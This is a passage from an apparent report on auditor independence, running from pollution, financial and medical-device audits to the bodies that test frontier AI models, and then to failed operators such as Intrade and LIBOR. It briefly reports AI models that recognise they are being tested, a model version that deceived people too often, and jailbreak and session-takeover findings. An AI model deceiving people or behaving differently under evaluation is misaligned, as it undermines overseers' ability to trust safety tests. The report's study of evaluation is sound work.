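The model leaves out the money an auditor saves by not doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper visits and samples would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice. Even if random assignment reduced V to zero, an auditor with a 2 per cent chance of being caught would save 26,000 rupees by inventing the readings, against an expected penalty of 10,000. Re-checks would remove that incentive, but if plants could still choose their auditors, those with the most to hide would look for one willing to take the risk and could offer a bribe to cover it.

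The old system had a severe penalty on paper, but the regulator rarely checked the reports, so the expected penalty (p × L) stayed low. Raising the penalty alone would have achieved little.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and sold it consulting services. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, just over half of it for non-audit work. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

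Andersen's revenue was more than $9 billion a year, so Enron's fees were worth little compared with the firm's survival. But the partners who handled the account depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. V can therefore be large for the people making the decision even when it is small for the company, while most of L falls on colleagues who had nothing to do with the audit.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect auditors of public companies and punish poor work. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. These changes made poor work more likely to be detected and made each client less valuable to its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, supported a rule forcing companies to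 change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. An AAA rating was supposed to mark the safest investments. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) summarised a Senate investigation of two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). It reported that by April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk status 93 per cent of the AAA securities backed by risky "subprime" mortgages that were issued in 2006, and 91 per cent of those issued in 2007.

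Some of this was honest error. The agencies had little data on how new kinds of mortgage would perform, and their models assumed too few defaults. But the investigators also found emails about keeping customers. An S&P analyst wrote that a new model could have come out months earlier, but staff had to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages so that the agency wouldn't lose business to its rivals. Bankers pressed the agencies to remove analysts who resisted them, and the agencies sometimes kept those analysts off the bankers' deals.

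S&P also made its model for mortgage securities much stricter in July 2006 but chose not to re-test the securities it had already rated. Moody's made a similar choice. Investors in older securities continued to rely on ratings that the agencies might no longer have given. Re-testing those securities would have angered the banks that paid for the ratings, but it would have warned investors sooner.

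Research cited by Duflo and colleagues indicates that some people at one rating agency knew more than its ratings showed, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely. The team that monitored existing securities judged some complex mortgage products more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) argued that credit rating agencies had too little incentive to be right because a few large firms dominated the market, courts gave them near immunity from liability, and the issuers of the securities paid them. In the model, payment by issuers made V high and legal immunity kept L low.

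Congress came close to trying random assignment for credit rating agencies too. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, so that banks could not pick the most generous one. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea, then introduce the system unless it found a better one, according to the text in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). The SEC's December 2012 report recommended holding a roundtable discussion, according to the law firm Orrick. Issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies.

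A similar argument is now under way over private credit, which is lending outside banks and public bond markets. Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia Business School found ratings that systematically understated risk. According to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, the rating agency KBRA objected that the researchers had inferred the ratings inflation from accounting losses instead of measuring it directly. The Gujarat auditors' readings were easier to check because an engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later, whereas investors may wait years to learn whether a rating was too generous.

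### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across the European Union.

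TÜV said its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it had no duty to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It also said PIP's fraud was undetectable. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone beforehand. Even if TÜV knew nothing of the fraud, its certificate was worth little because the inspectors had examined a system on paper, while patients took the certificate as a judgement on the implants.

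Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have checked PIP more closely. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. In February 2021 a French appeals court held that such evidence existed. The court said TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). It ordered TÜV to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. But German courts dismissed every claim against the company, in more than 240 decisions by the count in TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

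The scandal heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Certifiers must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Like Gujarat's re-checks, this raises the chance of detection, but here the certifier does the checking itself. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The law firm CMS predicted that stricter duties and the threat of damages would make certification slower and more expensive, a cost that patients may bear.

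### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Auditors, like Arena, can lose business if people stop trusting them. If that threat is strong enough, L is very large and the audited firm can safely choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat is a rare place to test this, because researchers could use the re-checks to measure how honest each auditor was.

A second paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared 17 audit firms under the old system. Some were close to accurate, while the worst understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this difference could be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor faced about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties.

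Most likely, cleaner plants paid for honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said the agency could tell good auditors from bad ones. Reputation therefore supported a small market for honest auditors, but dirty plants had no reason to hire them. Most of the 17 firms understated pollution.

Andersen's clients left in large numbers in early 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The loss was about as large as a reputational penalty can be, and it may have frightened other auditors into taking more care. But it came only after Enron's failure had exposed the flaws in its audits, when investors had already lost their money.

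The rating agencies survived a much larger failure. Investors had few other agencies to turn to, and those had made similar mistakes. Many laws and regulations also used ratings to set how much capital a bank had to hold or what a pension fund could buy, so issuers needed a rating even from an agency that investors distrusted. A law that requires audits similarly gives auditors customers whether or not anyone believes them.

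Reputation works best when the people who rely on audits can soon tell whether an auditor was right, can choose a different one, and have some influence over which auditor the firm hires. Without a quick way to check, a lenient auditor can keep a good reputation for years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a few large audit firms may guard their reputations better than many small ones, but note that even very concentrated American markets failed when regulators did not watch them.

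### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 introduced paid audits of AI used in hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates or staff to promote have had to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias within the year before its use. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the law, the auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. But the employer or maker may choose and pay the auditor. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors therefore face less pressure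 to falsify results, but an honest audit may change little.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's team found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit (comptroller's release, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

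Those figures suggest that the city detects about 6 per cent of violations, though the sample is small and the comptroller called them only potential violations. At that rate, the maximum fine of $1,500 for a single violation has an expected cost of about $90. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a determined regulator could impose a much larger total. But an employer that expects no inspection could easily find it cheaper to skip the audit than to buy one, honest or false.

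The comptroller's review is mainly evidence about missing audits and weak enforcement, and it doesn't show how many published audits are wrong. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's own review of bias audits was inadequate and that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better complaint handling and more inspections would raise the chance of catching an employer with no audit, but to catch a false audit, someone would have to obtain the hiring data and recalculate the ratios.

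Two competent analysts with the same data and categories should get the same ratio, so this is closer to re-measuring a chimney's emissions than to judging a mortgage security. The city could re-check a random fifth of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would still need to make sure employers had handed over complete data, and to find those that had never commissioned an audit.

### Security audits of software companies

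Software companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the company protects data. A customer that sees a clean report may hand over sensitive records without inspecting the company's security. The software company chooses and pays the accounting firm, and the customer usually can't repeat the tests.

In the United States, another accounting firm reviews a sample of an auditor's work about every three years, and the sample can include SOC 2 reports. But the auditor under review generally chooses and pays the reviewer, so the review has the same conflict of interest as the audit. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had no say over which engineering college repeated their readings or when. Re-checks like Gujarat's are harder to arrange for the safety tests that METR and similar bodies run on frontier AI models, because the developer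 controls access to the model.

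## How independent are the bodies that test frontier AI models?

METR, a nonprofit, takes no money from the companies whose models it tests, so they can't reward a lenient report with more work, as a polluting plant in Gujarat could with its auditor. But a developer decides whether METR sees its unreleased models and internal records, and its contract with METR may let it remove passages from what METR publishes. The government institutes that test models are publicly funded, but they belong to departments that want AI companies to invest and to beat foreign rivals.

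### Four testers

METR depends on donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but accepts free use of the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. It has received charitable grants and does commercial work. It has tested models made by OpenAI, which is also its partner in research on making models less deceptive.

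The other two are the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Donors and customers | British government | US government |
| Who grants access to unreleased models? | The developer | The developer | The developer, voluntarily | The developer, voluntarily |
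| How long does testing last? | Three to eleven weeks for recent work inside companies | Sometimes under two weeks before a release | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Who may edit or block publication? | The developer can often redact, and has sometimes held a veto | The developer often publishes the findings itself | The institute, within confidentiality terms | The department, within confidentiality terms |
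| What if the developer refuses? | METR can test only released models | Apollo can test only released models | The institute can't insist | CAISI can't generally insist |

These bodies also have ties to one another. The UK institute is one of METR's donors, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies.

A developer that refuses to cooperate risks little more than embarrassment. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not at first publish a full account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in a letter of breaking a public pledge, but the letter carried no penalty.

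A test can be nearly worthless if the tester has too little time, even if nobody interferes. Anthropic gave Apollo a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. The model often said it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much and declined to give a formal assessment. In 2025, Apollo had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often. Anthropic published that advice and said it had largely fixed the problem.

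### The right to redact

Anthropic had the right to veto a review that METR published in October 2026, or to redact any part of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that the company had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed. OpenAI also reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from the report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

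A veto over publication can mislead readers even if developers seldom use it. Suppose a tester writes 20 reviews, 8 of them unfavourable, and developers block 4 of those 8. Readers then see 16 reviews, 4 of them unfavourable, and conclude that 25 per cent of the tests went badly when the true share was 40 per cent.

In May 2026, METR published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

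METR's later contracts also let it tell readers when a redaction matters. Four developers took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where marked, an assurance it could not give in November.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

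On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and space in its offices, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also had deep access at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher spent three weeks testing the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

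METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions at Anthropic, but the company could decline individual requests for information. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

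Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

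METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help and at twice the old pace with it.

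METR had also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR's figure of 1.97 came from the private version. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

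In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The timing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind, but METR's access had let it find a difference in wording that no outside reader could have noticed.

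### What a reader can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what had sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals and could add to the danger that METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from scrutiny. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

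Readers can still follow the benchmark analysis and see how the estimate changes under different assumptions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where a conclusion depends on undisclosed evidence.

Released models allow a partial check, but they give weaker support for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change. The case for a lasting change therefore relies heavily on scores from models that outsiders can't run and METR didn't run.

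The 80 per cent estimate is even harder to check, because it is a subjective judgement based partly on redacted evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with legal authority, though they would have political interests of their own.

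### Governments as testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July it signed one with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British infrastructure and closer work with the institute. The same department therefore seeks partnerships with the companies whose models it tests.

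In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models. It was also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which gives it a declared interest in American companies' success.

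Politically captured institutes would probably be hard on foreign models and overlook faults in domestic ones. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek partly fits that description. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, a subject the White House had chosen that July, but ran no matching test for American government narratives.

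That choice of questions was political, but that doesn't make the measurements false. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can repeat the tests of its safeguards, and CAISI would run a high risk of being caught if it invented results.

CAISI has also found faults in American products. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The same report covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots, a subject well outside security in the narrow sense.

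But the public learned of the ChatGPT Agent flaws from OpenAI, after it had fixed them, and the British report mostly described trends without naming developers. Outsiders cannot tell what either institute found but did not publish. The published evaluations give little reason to suspect false results, but they are good evidence that ministers influence what gets tested.

### Expertise and independence

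Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

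The objection about authority is hard to answer, since METR needs Anthropic's permission for access. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, but METR has still criticised the company. METR's staff also did not simply find what they expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, now on its technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

People who understand frontier AI research well enough to examine it have often worked at a developer or have friends who do. That knowledge helped METR interpret informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and faster work by individuals need not speed up the company's progress as much. An auditor with no ties to the industry and no experience of it might have presented the figure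 as a main finding.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries that people are discussing audits too early. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but an AI auditor has to rely much more on personal judgement. Readers therefore need to see the evidence, which they mostly could not do in November.

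### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more optimistic about audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including how they use models internally and make decisions about safety. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust:

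| Level | Kind of audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | A broader audit of the company's risks, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller audit that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
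| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic covered a range of private evidence that seems to go beyond AAL-1, but METR still had to trust the company's scores. METR had acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but don't settle on one.

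Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. The public might receive a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full one. In a case like METR's assessment, someone outside management could then compare the conclusions with the hidden evidence. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed.

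Longer waiting periods would shrink the already small group of people who can do this work. The paper suggests that auditors could form consortia, so a team might pair people who know AI research with others who have no ties to the company. Employees of METR and Apollo are among the paper's many authors, and both organisations could gain work and influence if audits became normal.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is more cautious about third-party assessments. Its 2025 report presents them as a way to confirm or supplement a developer's own tests where outsiders add something useful, and stresses the need to protect sensitive information. This approach lets companies use specialists efficiently, but it also lets a company that wants to avoid bad findings decide that it doesn't need outside help.

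The concern about security is reasonable. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a tester that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and deeper access makes it more attractive.

### What the law requires

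Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Because the law places this duty on developers, each will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. Unless the state also checks the auditors' work, it would rely on professional standards and reputation to keep them honest.

California and New York require disclosure but no audit. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. At the federal level, Anthropic has signed a White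 House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this is only a promise.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most advanced models to have qualified independent evaluators test them. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The second exception makes sense while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time for testing or demanded a veto over publication.

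The AI Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The office can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses, a power that METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes lack. The office still needs people who know how to use that access, and it already pays METR for technical advice on the risk that humans lose control of AI.

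## What happens to open bets, prizes and contracts when the operator closes?

A tester funded by donations or investors may close while rules still rely on it. The best evidence on what happens when an operator closes comes from outside AI. The damage depends mostly on what the operator leaves behind: customers' money, disputes that only it could settle, or a measure that other people still use.

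### Intrade's missing money

Intrade, the Irish exchange that had ruled on the North Korean missile contract in 2006, stopped trading on 10 March 2013. In a closing statement reproduced by Sethi in *A Prediction Market Mystery*, Intrade said it had found circumstances that might include financial irregularities, and that Irish law therefore required its directors to stop trading and settle every account. The CFTC had already accused Intrade of selling to ordinary American customers and of falsely certifying that it didn't, according to Quartz's *Online prediction market Intrade shuts down, cites possible ‘financial irregularities’* (2013), but that was not the immediate cause of the closure.

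Traders had 32,576 open positions on Intrade the evening it stopped trading, including bets on the next pope and the 2016 US election, according to The Irish Times' *Intrade ceases trading activity* (2013). Intrade closed them all at "fair market value". A share paid $10 if the event happened and nothing if it didn't, so someone who held 100 shares priced at $4 received a credit of $400, whatever happened later. No one had to rule on events years away, and the method treated buyers and sellers alike as long as the last price was reasonable. Under the same method, a 26.5-cent "Yes" share in Polymarket's contract on Arena's score would pay 26.5 cents if Arena closed, whereas the contract's actual fallback clause would pay nothing.

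But the credits were worth only what Intrade could pay, and it froze all payments. It soon disclosed that its cash, including customers' deposits, was about $700,000 less than it owed customers. It asked those with larger balances to wait for part of their money so it could avoid liquidation. Its auditors had already raised concerns about roughly $2.6 million in poorly documented payments, some to accounts in the name of its founder, who had died in 2011. It isn't clear how much the customers who waited recovered.

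The usual protection is to segregate customers' money by keeping it in separate accounts that the company and its creditors can't touch. A rule requiring this is not enough if nobody checks the accounts. British rules required segregation when WorldSpreads, a betting firm in London, failed in March 2012. The regulator found that the firm had mixed customers' money with its own and that about £13 million was missing, according to the FCA's *News for WorldSpreads Customers*. WorldSpreads customers were still better placed than Intrade's, because Britain's compensation scheme covered each customer's eligible losses up to £50,000.

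### A prize with no money and no judge

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Its staff estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if advanced AI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and suffer a permanent catastrophe. The Future Fund promised $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this estimate down to 7 per cent or up to 35 per cent. It made similar offers for its estimates of when such AI would arrive, and would pay up to $1.5 million for a larger shift.

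FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later, on 11 November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Contestants lost the judges as well as the money, which left them with a weaker claim than Intrade's customers, who could show an account balance. An entrant could claim a prize only if the staff had changed their minds, and after they resigned nobody could establish whether they would have.

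Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on AI risk, soon offered a partial substitute. Open Philanthropy (2022) announced that its own contest would accept work posted after 23 September, so people who had started writing for the Future Fund could still enter. Open Philanthropy (2023) acknowledged that the prizes were "much smaller", totalling $225,000 for six winners. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and two first prizes of $50,000 each.

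Open Philanthropy's new contest gave entrants another chance to win, but it did not take over the Future Fund's promise to pay anyone who moved its estimates far enough, however many people did so. Open Philanthropy would pay exactly six people for raising new considerations that could influence its views. An essay good enough to earn $500,000 under the first rules might have won $50,000 under the second, or nothing if six others seemed better.

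The Future Fund could have put the prize money in a separate account and named an outside judge to take over if its staff left. Even then, the money might not have been safe, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim money it gave away before it failed. The charity Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million it had received from FTX and its foundation.

### Contracts that named a closed arbitrator

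Until July 2009, tens of millions of American credit card agreements named the National Arbitration Forum to settle disputes, according to *Arbitration Firm Agrees to Settle False Advertising Case* (Zale, 2009). A company that wanted to collect a debt could file a claim with the Forum instead of a court. The Forum then assigned an arbitrator, whose ruling was binding. Lenders wrote these agreements, so they chose who would settle their disputes with cardholders.

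On 14 July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for fraud and false advertising, alleging that it had presented itself as neutral while hiding its ties to the debt collection industry. According to the complaint, funds run by one New York firm had invested in both the Forum and a large debt collector. Law firms with ties to that collector had filed nearly 60 per cent of the Forum's roughly 214,000 collection cases in 2006.

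The Forum denied the allegations. In a statement in the Star Tribune's *St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer arbitration disputes* (2009), it pointed out that Swanson had not accused the arbitrators of unfair rulings and argued that their independence guaranteed fairness. That defence is weak if arbitrators depend on the Forum for work. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor and former Forum arbitrator, said the Forum stopped giving her a credit card company's cases after she ruled against the company. No court tested the allegations, because within a week the Forum agreed, without admitting fault, to take no new consumer cases from 24 July. It kept its internet domain name disputes business, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009).

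Millions of agreements now named an arbitrator that would refuse the case. Law firms advised companies to revise their terms, but many disputes arose under old agreements without a fallback clause, and judges had to decide whether the parties still had to arbitrate. The Federal Arbitration Act requires a court to appoint a substitute if the parties' method fails or if "for any other reason" there is a lapse in naming an arbitrator. Many courts recognised an exception when the choice of forum was "integral" to the agreement, meaning that the parties had agreed to arbitrate before this body or not at all. In those cases, the arbitration clause failed and the dispute stayed in court. If the choice was a secondary, practical matter, the court could appoint someone else.

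When the National Arbitration Forum stopped hearing consumer cases, judges relied mainly on a contract's wording to decide whether another arbitrator could replace it, and they disagreed. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), a laptop buyer's contract said that disputes would be resolved "exclusively and finally" by arbitration administered by the Forum. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia thought "exclusively" could be meant to rule out either lawsuits or other arbitrators. Because federal policy favours arbitration, two of the three judges resolved the doubt in favour of arbitration and allowed a substitute.

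Two other appeals courts reached opposite results on payday loan agreements with very similar clauses. In *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013), the court in Chicago allowed a substitute arbitrator and doubted that the Act contained an "integral" exception. In *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), the court in New York held that the parties had agreed to arbitrate only before the Forum, so the borrower could sue.

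Both readings are defensible. A borrower who agreed to arbitrate may not have cared who ran the process. But the lender may have picked the Forum because it expected favourable rulings, in which case it seems odd for a court to repair the lender's clause. Both sides had a lot at stake, since a case in open court could become a class action. The companies that drafted these agreements could have avoided the argument by adding one sentence that named a second arbitrator.

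### How banks manipulated LIBOR

Courts could handle the Forum's closure case by case, but that would have been impossible for the end of the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR). The Congressional Record's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of 2021* estimates that more than $200 trillion of contracts worldwide used LIBOR as their settlement source. For example, a company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points", so its interest payments rose and fell with the market.

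Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks, though it didn't need to have actually borrowed at that rate. The operator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest to get LIBOR. The banks also held huge positions in contracts that LIBOR settled, so they had a financial stake in the rate they helped set.

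Dropping the extremes limited how far one bank could move the average, but a false submission could still change it. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.15 per cent. The middle eight average 3.075 per cent. If the bank that had submitted 3.11 submits 3.00 instead, the operator drops the false figure, but a lower honest one moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.065. On $10 billion of contracts, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

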